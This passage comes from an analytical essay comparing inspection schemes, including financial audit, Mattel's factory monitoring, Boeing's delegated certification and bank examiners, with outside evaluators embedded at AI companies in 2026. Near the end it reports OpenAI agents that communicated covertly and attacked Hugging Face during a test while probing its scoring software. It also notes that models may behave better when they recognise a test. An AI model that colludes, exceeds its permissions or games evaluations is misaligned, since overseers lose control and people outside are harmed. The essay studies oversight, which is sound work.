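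The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group and one of GNI's early members, left in October 2013. That summer, documents leaked by Edward Snowden had revealed how extensively the US National Security Agency collected data from internet companies. Secrecy laws stopped the companies from telling even their GNI partners about the orders they received. The foundation concluded that it could no longer sign GNI's statements while the companies could not speak freely about their own privacy and security systems.

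The government had imposed the secrecy, and no choice of assessor would have lifted it. A GNI assessment could therefore approve a company's handling of government demands without covering some of the most important ones. Companies can also withhold trade secrets and their lawyers' advice from assessors. An AI inspector would meet the same limits at a company that does classified work. The inspector could at least list what she was not allowed to examine, so that nobody mistakes a gap in the evidence for a clean result.

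Under joint governance like GNI's, outsiders vote on the verdict, but the company still chooses who collects the facts. In Bangladesh, a jointly appointed chief inspector collected the facts, and no board had to vote on them before publication.

### Financial audit: Enron and Arthur Andersen

Financial audit is the oldest and largest of these designs. American companies that sell shares to the public must have an outside firm check their accounts. Until 2002, the accounting profession mostly regulated itself.

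Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding large debts in off-the-books partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing, so it was partly checking its own work.

The argument that reputation keeps inspectors honest fails badly here. Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion a year, more than 150 times what Enron paid it, and on the earlier model's numbers ten clients should have been enough to keep it honest. But partners in Houston largely decided what to tell Enron, and their careers depended on that one client. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist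 at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Soon after the discussion, following complaints from Enron, the firm removed him from Enron matters.

A jury convicted Arthur Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm, which had about 85,000 employees, collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. Even a penalty this large deters only people who expect to bear it and think they might be caught.

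### Inspecting the auditors

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act left the auditee-pays model in place but put several barriers between auditor and client:

- An auditor may not sell the same client certain other services, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of its financial systems. It may still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.
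- The audit committee, made up of independent directors, hires, pays and oversees the auditor, so that the managers whose figures are under review do not.
- The lead partner on an audit must hand over to someone else after five years, though the company can keep the same firm.
- A firm can't audit a company for a year after one of its auditors on that client takes a top financial job there.

The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, appoints the board's five members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies and brokers fund the work through a compulsory levy based largely on their size, so a company can't reduce its share by hiring a lenient auditor. Audit firms can't threaten to switch to another inspector.

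The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose audits, read the auditor's files and check whether the evidence was strong enough to support the opinion. This is a form of re-inspection, so it raises *q* in the earlier model.

The inspectors found serious deficiencies in 40% of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024. A deficiency means the auditor signed without enough evidence, but the accounts may still have been correct. The inspectors mostly pick audits that look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower. Even so, these rates are high for an industry that has had inspectors for two decades.

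The published reports don't name the clients whose audits were deficient. They also leave out criticisms of a firm's overall quality controls, which the board publishes only if the firm doesn't fix the problems within a year. This is a useful compromise between INPO's secrecy and full publication, because a firm can keep the criticisms private only by fixing the problems.

Some of the best evidence that the inspections work comes from comparing countries that let the board in with countries that refused. A 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux looked at foreign companies listed in the United States. Auditors the board could inspect reported more weaknesses and more doubts about companies' survival than auditors it could not. Clients of the auditors open to inspection also manipulated earnings less. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways, but the result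 is consistent with the one from Gujarat.

Re-inspection improves all audits only if auditors can't tell which ones the inspectors will choose. Between 2015 and 2017, senior staff at KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, obtained secret lists of the audits that the audit oversight board planned to inspect, and used them to review and improve the files before the inspections. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

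Critics say that the board costs too much, duplicates the SEC's work and punishes minor lapses in paperwork. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its duties to the SEC. Congress dropped the measure after the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. But the board's chair, Erica Williams, left that July at the request of the SEC's new chairman, and the SEC invited applications for all five seats. The levy protects the board from the firms it inspects, but a government that wants less demanding inspections can still replace the board's members or try to abolish it.

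Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They propose a non-profit body whose standards would need final government approval and which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Under the Accord and the other three designs, nobody outside the scheme routinely checks how good its inspectors are, and the proposed body would address that weakness. INPO comes closest to an exception because the NRC inspects the same plants. The accounting board can judge an auditor's file against detailed rules that took the profession decades to write, but its AI counterpart would first have to help write the rules. Otherwise, its inspectors could confirm only that auditors had followed their own chosen methods.

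The table sets out the four designs as they work now, with Responsible Care in its certified form.

| Choice | Responsible Care | INPO | GNI | US financial audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | The trade association; companies set their own targets | The industry, through INPO | Companies and outside groups together | Public and private bodies under the SEC |
| Who picks the inspector | The company, from approved firms | INPO | The company, from an accredited list | The client's independent directors; the PCAOB picks which audits to re-inspect |
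| Who pays | The company | All the utilities together | The company | The client pays the auditor; a levy pays the PCAOB |
| What the inspector may see | Records, staff and some of the plants | The plant, its staff and its operating data | Policies and selected cases, except secret or privileged material | The client's books; the PCAOB sees the auditor's files |
| Who publishes | No public audit report required; companies report their audit status to the association | Nobody; other chief executives see the grades | GNI, in summary | The auditor publishes its opinion; the PCAOB publishes part of its findings |
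| What follows from failure | The association's disciplinary process | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, possible NRC action | Special review, then expulsion | Fines or a ban for the auditor |
| Evidence of effect | None found on emissions or accidents from certification | Large safety gains, but no comparison group | Every company passed in three rounds | Better audits where the PCAOB can inspect |

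## What changes when the firm that funds the inspection also builds the product?

The brands in the Bangladesh Accord paid for inspections of factories that other firms owned, so when a factory failed inspection, the brands could buy from another. A company that signed the White House Accord will hire an auditor to examine its own work. If the auditor finds a serious fault, the company must delay its product or release it with the fault. The company also keeps the records the auditor needs, sets the release date, and may provide the auditor's workspace.

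### Four roles

Any inspection scheme has four roles: making the promise, paying the inspector, building the product, and giving the inspector access. The firm that builds the product is usually also the one that gives access. The table shows who holds each role in the cases discussed here, and who can end the inspector's work.

| Scheme | Who promises | Who pays | Who builds the product and undergoes inspection | Who can end the inspector's work |
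|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh Accord | Brands | Brands | Factories | The joint committee, for proven misconduct or incompetence |
| Mattel's suppliers | Mattel | Mattel | Suppliers | Mattel |
| Mattel's own plants | Mattel | Mattel | Mattel | Mattel |
| Boeing | Boeing, under federal rules | Boeing | Boeing | The regulator, though Boeing controls the inspectors' careers |
| National banks | Banks, under federal rules | Banks, through compulsory fees | Banks | The regulator |
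| White House Accord | Each AI company | Not stated; each company hires its own auditor | Each AI company | Each AI company |

A firm can lose more by acting on an inspector's findings when it builds the product itself than when it buys from a supplier it can replace. Suppose a brand buys $10 million of shirts a year from a factory that refuses to install fire doors, and the next-best factory charges 5% more. Switching would cost the brand $500,000 a year. The brand might hesitate, but it would still have shirts to sell. Now suppose an AI company is about to release a model, each day of delay costs it $2 million, and a $3 million audit finds a problem that takes 30 days to fix. No other firm can supply the model in the meantime, so the delay would cost the company $60 million, twenty times the price of the audit.

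A foundation could pay the $3 million instead. The auditor would no longer have to please the company to earn her fee, which would remove the conflict of interest behind many of the false reports in Gujarat. She could also afford tests that the company would not have bought. But the company would still lose $60 million if she reported the fault, so it would have a reason to obstruct her work.

The company would also have the means to limit the inspection. It knows which logs and documents exist, while the auditor has to guess what to ask for. It can hand over a model a week before the launch, leaving her time for only a few tests. If she works in its offices, it issues her pass and computer, and she eats lunch with its staff. More money might pay for a larger team in that last week, but it wouldn't give her more time. She needs the right to a minimum testing period, to choose her own samples,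 and to report to someone who can hold back the product.

The reform in Gujarat worked even though the inspected plants were the polluters, but those plants had no right to refuse the audit or the auditor. A voluntary scheme that copied only Gujarat's central fund would lack this compulsion. Brundage and colleagues treat payment and control of the audit as separate problems. They want urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on AI companies, and they also want auditors to choose their own criteria and adjust an audit's scope when new issues emerge.

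### Mattel's monitoring council

Mattel, which makes Barbie dolls, produces some of its toys in its own plants and buys the rest from suppliers. In November 1997 it announced the Global Manufacturing Principles, a code of conduct for its own plants and its suppliers that covered matters such as wages, working hours, child labour and safety. It asked S. Prakash Sethi, a management professor in New York and a known critic of how companies treated workers abroad, to organise the monitoring. According to *Toymaking in China, Mattel's Way* (Barboza and Story, 2007), Sethi agreed only on condition that he could publish his reports uncensored.

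The Mattel Independent Monitoring Council (MIMCO) worked under unusually strong terms for the time. *Monitoring Mattel* (Wong and Frost, 2000) describes a three-member council with complete access to Mattel's plants, workers and payroll records and complete discretion over what to publish. The council turned Mattel's code into more than 200 specific standards, such as the number of bathrooms per 100 workers, so that different auditors would reach similar conclusions. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the payroll. Verité, a nonprofit, interviewed workers in private and in their own languages, using more than 100 questions.

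Mattel kept some influence. Its top managers agreed to the standards, and each plant's managers sent the council a report on their own compliance at least a week before the audit, so they had time to prepare. Mattel could also end the arrangement.

The first audit, in 1999, covered eight plants in four Asian countries, which handled about 70% of Mattel's production. The council concluded that the plants generally complied with the code, but it also published many faults. In Indonesia, up to 32 workers slept in one dormitory room. At the Chang'an plant in southern China, which employed 5,000 people, 73% of the workers interviewed said they had received no overtime pay during their probation. The plant also withheld deposits from some workers' wages, which broke Chinese law. Payroll records at the Chinese plants were so confusing that the council could not tell whether the plants met its wage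 standards (Los Angeles Times' *Asian Mattel Plants Found to Meet Standards*).

The council published that last point, though a monitor who wanted to please Mattel could have left it out. In June 2000 the council returned to re-inspect two of the Chinese plants. By then Mattel had introduced a new payroll system and new payslips, which MIMCO (2000) and its accountants found satisfactory. Mattel had made the promise, paid the monitors and owned or controlled the plants, and the inspection still led to a real improvement.

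*Mattel, Inc.: Global Manufacturing Principles (GMP)* (2010), a case study by Sethi, Veral and two colleagues, describes compliance over the programme's nine years as a bell-shaped curve. Some operating managers resisted at first because they worried about how the code would affect their usual targets, but top management responded quickly and provided the resources. Compliance improved, and plant managers began to take pride in the published results. It began to decline after Mattel's own plants had met all the easy targets and attention turned to the suppliers. Sethi led the monitoring and so had an interest in presenting it as a success, which makes his account of its failure more credible.

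Mattel's own plants did better than its suppliers, probably because Mattel could simply order its own plants to make changes such as redesigning a payslip. The four roles alone would suggest the opposite, since Mattel could move orders away from a bad supplier, as the Bangladesh brands could, but couldn't respond to a bad report on its own plant by buying elsewhere. Moving orders costs money, though, and nobody could make Mattel spend it. A brand in Bangladesh faced arbitration if it kept buying from a factory that refused repairs, whereas Mattel had made its promise alone and could drop it without anyone's agreement.

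Even Mattel's own plants did not fix every problem. China Labor Watch's *Deterioration of Mattel's Labor Conditions* (2012) reports that the monitors, who by then worked through a nonprofit centre bearing Sethi's name, criticised excessive overtime in every report from 2001 to 2008, yet it never improved. The published reports led the plants to make inexpensive changes, such as new payslips, but shorter hours would have meant hiring more workers or making fewer toys before Christmas.

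By 2008 the monitors had lost patience with the suppliers. They normally made one formal audit every three years, but had made three in three years at supplier plants. They wrote that they were "not satisfied with the integrity" of the audit and that further recommendations would probably change little unless Mattel insisted on them. In 2009 Mattel moved to the toy industry's own inspection scheme. Reports shrank from 30 or 40 pages to about two per plant and covered only the seven plants Mattel owned. All seven received a seal of compliance, although the audits found 80 to 120 hours of overtime at the Chinese plants, where the legal limit was 36 hours a month.

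China Labor Watch, a campaign group, suspects that Mattel and the monitors parted on bad terms, but it offers no direct evidence. Sethi and his co-authors give more ordinary reasons for the split. Mattel saw no economic benefit in being stricter than its competitors, which suffered no harm for doing less. Then a series of widely publicised product recalls took up top management's attention.

The recalls also show that a good inspection can be narrow. In July 2007, Barboza and Story reported that independent analysts and even watchdog groups thought Mattel might be the best role model for operating in China. The next month, Mattel was recalling toys with too much lead in their paint, about 2 million in all. The monitors had examined working conditions, while Mattel let its more reliable suppliers regularly test their own toys and did spot checks only every three months, according to UPI (2007).

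Outside money could have kept Sethi's team employed after 2009, but the team would still have needed Mattel's permission to enter its plants. In the autumn of 2012, China Labor Watch investigators worked without permission, taking jobs at three factories that made Mattel toys and interviewing workers outside a fourth. At one supplier, they found that managers paid for Sunday work in cash and kept it off the records, so an auditor who relied on the payroll would have missed it. They also found that managers threatened to fire anyone who reported working in the production area after 9:30 in the evening.

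### Boeing employees who certify Boeing aircraft

An American aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that each new design meets federal safety rules. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, and Congress has let it delegate some of this work since the 1920s. A rule change in 2005 let it delegate to a whole organisation, and Boeing has held such an authorisation since 2009. FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, a report that outside and government experts completed in 2024, explains how this works. In outline:

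1. Boeing's design engineers prepare tests and analyses to show that a part complies with the rules.
2. A member of a special unit, who is also a Boeing employee, reviews this evidence and decides on the FAA's behalf whether the part complies.
3. An FAA team oversees the unit.

More than 1,000 people at Boeing do work on behalf of the FAA. Boeing pays their salaries, but when they do this work, the law treats them as separate from the company and requires them to be independent of it.

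Delegation covered much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017. The plane had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push its nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The fullest investigation of how the plane won approval is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote.

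The committee obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not measure how many gave in to the pressure. But if almost a third of a company's inspectors are afraid to report pressure, the regulator can't rely on complaints to learn how common it is.

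The committee also documented several cases in which these employees did not pass on information that could have made the aircraft safer. In at least one, according to Business Jet Traveler, an employee raised a concern inside Boeing in 2016 but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. Boeing had an aircraft to sell, and the regulator that could have refused to approve it never received the warning.

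Public employees also gave way to Boeing. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020)). Boeing did not pay those managers, so paying inspectors with money from outside the company would not have prevented this on its own.

### Boeing after the reform

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Under the act, the FAA must approve each new member of the unit and give members advisers from its own staff, and it can fine supervisors who interfere with members' work. In 2021 Boeing separated the unit's administration from the design engineers and the business units, and in 2022 it appointed an ombudsperson whom members could ask for help.

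The act also required the expert review. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, analysed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. It concluded that the reorganisation had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still retaliate through salaries and through furlough rankings, which determine whom the company sends home first when work is short. Some employees reported that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or gave them assignments they hadn't asked for.

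Despite the reorganisation, some engineers in the unit still reported to their old supervisors and had little or no contact with the new ones. An engineer's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, could also take part in the yearly audit of her work for the FAA. The panel asked Boeing for figures to show whether the reforms were working, but Boeing provided none.

If the FAA paid the unit's members and decided on their promotions, Boeing's managers would lose their influence over the members' salaries and furloughs. Outside funding would help more here than it would have at Mattel. It would not solve another problem, which the panel found through interviews with FAA staff. FAA managers had still made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit's members and the FAA's own oversight team, without consulting either.

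The panel saw for itself how a company can control evidence. Boeing had stamped the documents as proprietary and the panel had signed confidentiality agreements, so it could not publish the documents' contents or use assistants to help find evidence. Some employees said Boeing's legal department had briefed them before their interviews. Boeing may have had good reasons for all of this, and it did answer requests for documents. But the panel, even with a mandate from Congress, did not have the freedom to publish that Sethi's contract with Mattel had provided.

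The panel also examined executive pay. Product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual bonus awarded for 2022, although executives' long-term pay depended partly on completing safety training. A manager who delayed an aircraft for safety reasons could lose more from the other parts of the bonus than they gained from the safety part.

In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were directed only at Boeing (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). In April of that year, Senator Maria Cantwell had said that interference was still occurring and that the FAA had cut Boeing's deadline for an action plan from six months to 90 days (Office of Senator Maria Cantwell, 2024).

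The FAA has kept the basic arrangement, and in May 2025 it renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years. It had taken back the final safety sign-off of individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and of 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it returned some of this work to Boeing, with the company and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

### Public examiners inside banks and nuclear plants

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors can spend years at one company's site while working for the government. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long kept teams of examiners in the offices of the largest ones. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually has at least two inspectors at each nuclear plant.

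Banks and nuclear operators both provide most of their regulators' funding. Banks pay the comptroller's office a fee based largely on their size, and nuclear operators pay fees to the NRC. But these fees are compulsory, like the levy that funds inspections of financial auditors, so *p* in the earlier model stays close to zero. Whether the payer can stop paying evidently matters more than where the money comes from. A bank can sometimes escape its regulator, though, by switching from a federal to a state charter.

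Both agencies also limit how long an inspector can stay at the same bank or plant. The comptroller's office moves the lead examiner of a large bank after about five years, and the NRC moves its inspectors after at most seven. Under a 2004 law, a senior bank examiner who leaves the government must wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised.

These rules protect inspectors against obvious forms of influence, but they can still become too deferential. In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. The New York Fed oversaw several of the country's largest banks and paid its examiners out of its own income.

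Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) described Fed supervisors who deferred too much to the banks. They depended on the banks for information and worried that a confrontation would make it harder to get. One employee had seen supervisors come to favour the banks they regulated, a process called capture, within three weeks on the job. But much of the problem was internal. Staff hesitated to disagree with their bosses, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. Beim recommended hiring people who would challenge others, even if some of them were disruptive.

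The report relied on interviews with staff just after a disaster, when people tend to remember giving warnings that they only wish they had given. It can't measure how much capture contributed to the crisis. Still, the examiners' pay did not depend on any bank, and Beim's criticisms came largely from people who worked with the examiners.

In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest, but her superiors disagreed. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after about seven months. She had secretly recorded some meetings, and journalists published excerpts in 2014. The Fed said it had dismissed her for her performance, and a court rejected her lawsuit. The case doesn't settle whether she was right about Goldman, but any colleague who watched it would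 have learned that disagreeing with superiors could be risky.

State-chartered banks provide stronger evidence. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many of them on a schedule fixed by law, so researchers can compare how two agencies rate the same bank. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues found that federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did. More banks failed where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, which suggests that the federal downgrades were at least partly justified.

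The researchers found no evidence that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The gap was related to how much weight the agencies gave to local economic conditions and, to some extent, to differences in their resources. A state examiner may be lenient because she sees, correctly, that a strict rating will hurt local borrowers. Neither a cooling-off period nor a different source of pay would remove that motive.

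### The case for closeness

Keeping inspectors at a distance from the firm also has drawbacks. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, by Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, examines what happened when bank regulators closed local field offices. The banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more relative to their own capital and became more likely to fail than similar banks nearby. If closeness had mainly produced capture, the banks should have become safer when their examiners moved away. Closing an office may also disrupt supervision for other reasons, such as the loss of experienced staff, but that is another reason to keep people who know the bank.

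An examiner who works near a bank can notice a change that nobody thought to put in a report, and ask about it the same day. Boeing's unit members have a similar advantage because they know how the company designs its aircraft and whom to ask. The FAA evidently values how much these insiders can see. The FAA panel found that the agency's staff had asked them for information well beyond their official duties, for example about suppliers. The panel wanted the FAA to stop because such requests put members in an awkward position between their employer and the regulator.

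Strict separation can also make the product worse. At Boeing, some engineers had become reluctant to discuss compliance with members of the unit, even those not acting for the FAA at the time, because others might treat a heated discussion as interference. A designer who avoids such conversations may learn of a problem only after finishing the part. The panel therefore recommended that unit members remain free to mentor designers and help them prepare their evidence. It also warned that experienced members were leaving faster than Boeing could replace them, which would leave fewer people able to help.

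An inspector who knows a company well may still miss its faults, as the NRC's resident inspectors missed the acid leak at Davis-Besse. Federal agencies had roughly 100 staff working inside JPMorgan Chase by 2012, when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion. Being on site doesn't help much with problems in areas that nobody examines.

Rotating inspectors only partly solves this, and it also loses the knowledge they have built up. A new examiner has no loyalty to the bank's managers, but she may need a year to learn where its risks are, and the managers are best placed to teach her. Alternatively, inspectors can stay and collect the facts while someone with no relationship to the company reviews their conclusions. The NRC does some of this by sending specialist teams from its regional offices to plants that already have resident inspectors.

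Boeing's staff and FAA inspectors work alternate weeks, so the FAA could also check whether familiarity has led to leniency by comparing the faults each group records. Agarwal and colleagues made a similar comparison with bank ratings. If the aircraft are similar and Boeing's staff consistently find fewer faults, the FAA would have a reason to take the work back.

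## What can outside evaluators see and publish at AI companies?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Bank examiners who work on site have legal authority, but AI evaluators have only an agreement with the company. That agreement determines which records they can read, which employees they can question and how much they can tell the public.

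### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which can be used to compare such agreements. The third column of the table shows what those definitions imply.

| Level | How the auditor works | What a clean result leaves open | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly examines a particular system | The information may be wrong or incomplete, and other systems may have faults | The peak of existing practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier developers |
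| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company | The company may have hidden something on purpose | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Deception is harder but still possible | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Checks enough to rule out any deception that matters | Faults that neither the company nor the auditor has noticed | Not yet feasible |

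Suppose a company claims to monitor every copy of its newest model that its staff use. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the company's description of the monitoring software and test it on one system. At AAL-2, she would also interview engineers and compare the description with internal logs. At AAL-4, she would have to show that no unmonitored copy was running anywhere, which would probably require a full account of the company's computing hardware.

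Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. To protect trade secrets, they suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it.

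### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR assessments going back to March 2023. Developers cooperated on some of these, and in others METR used only models that were already public.

In 2025 METR reviewed a pilot version of Anthropic's risk report, in which the company sets out how dangerous it believes its models are. Anthropic gave METR three kinds of non-public evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to METR's questions, and interviews with key employees. METR could compare these with one another, but all of them came from Anthropic.

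METR next examined several companies at once for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company. The public report included only the non-public information that the companies approved, which was very little.

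SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. By October 2026 it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 edition, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

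METR reviewed a different section of the August report, about the danger that AI systems could automate AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and much other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could still publish that doubt.

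The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covers. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Readers in November mostly wanted to know about those models. Brundage and colleagues asked for findings that expire because of this problem.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

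The review was part of a larger METR project on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster progress leaves less time to discover a model's dangers and build safeguards. METR studied data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) dates this work from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people and the interviews at about fifteen.

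METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimate depends on the method, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress.

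Inside access led METR to a higher figure than the one Anthropic had published. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the company had not released. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

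Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted information, and state which findings depended on the redacted material. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss.

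Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are but can't check the reasoning. This is a serious loss because, as METR acknowledges, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same data.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in was much shorter. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate the agents' behavior. At first the three had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

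METR's 26 August report described about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Three people could not have read all of this in the time they had. If each had read for ten hours a day for all six days, they would have needed to get through more than six messages or files a minute. So the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

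This affects some findings more than others. A person can verify fairly quickly whether an agent took part in the attack, because its actions left a record. The agents' motives are harder to establish, because an investigator has to interpret what they wrote, and a summary that omits a key detail could change the interpretation.

Investigators can recheck a random sample of the AI agents' conclusions, but a sample can easily miss the one message that explains an attack, so they also need time to follow leads. OpenAI set the limit at six days, which is very little time for that.

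### The pledges of September 2026

Outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model, which nobody can learn by testing the model alone. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test.

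On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators as the first step in a plan to control the pace of AI development, and committed Anthropic to it. The same day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Neither company had yet published the terms.

OpenAI set out its preferences ten days later, listing four areas for outside assessment and seven principles, including time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Computer security researchers commonly accept such a delay, because a published weakness helps attackers until someone repairs it. The argument for delay is much weaker when the finding is that a company skipped a promised test, because no repair can change that.

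Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access, if they had too few resources, or if companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight in decisions.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. On 15 October it announced much fuller terms for METR. It is building a system with three tiers:

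1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, though Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after the current review.
2. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public.
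3. Evaluators in the highest tier have similar publishing rights and employee-like access. METR is the only one so far.

Six METR employees have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices.

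Press accounts disagree about what METR may see. In the Reuters story that NDTV carried, customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the model) are off limits. Another Reuters version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, lists these as grounds for redaction and includes only "certain" details of the architecture. An evaluator barred only from publishing architectural details can still use them to judge a risk, but without access to them it may not notice the risk at all.

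These terms were negotiated. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

The October terms limit redactions to narrow categories, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that work on the report began well before the embedded scheme and was separate from it (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The heavy redactions therefore show how much Anthropic removes when its right to redact is this broad, but they don't show that it broke its October promise.

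### OpenAI's four pilots

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Each agreement has its own terms and covers a different subject.

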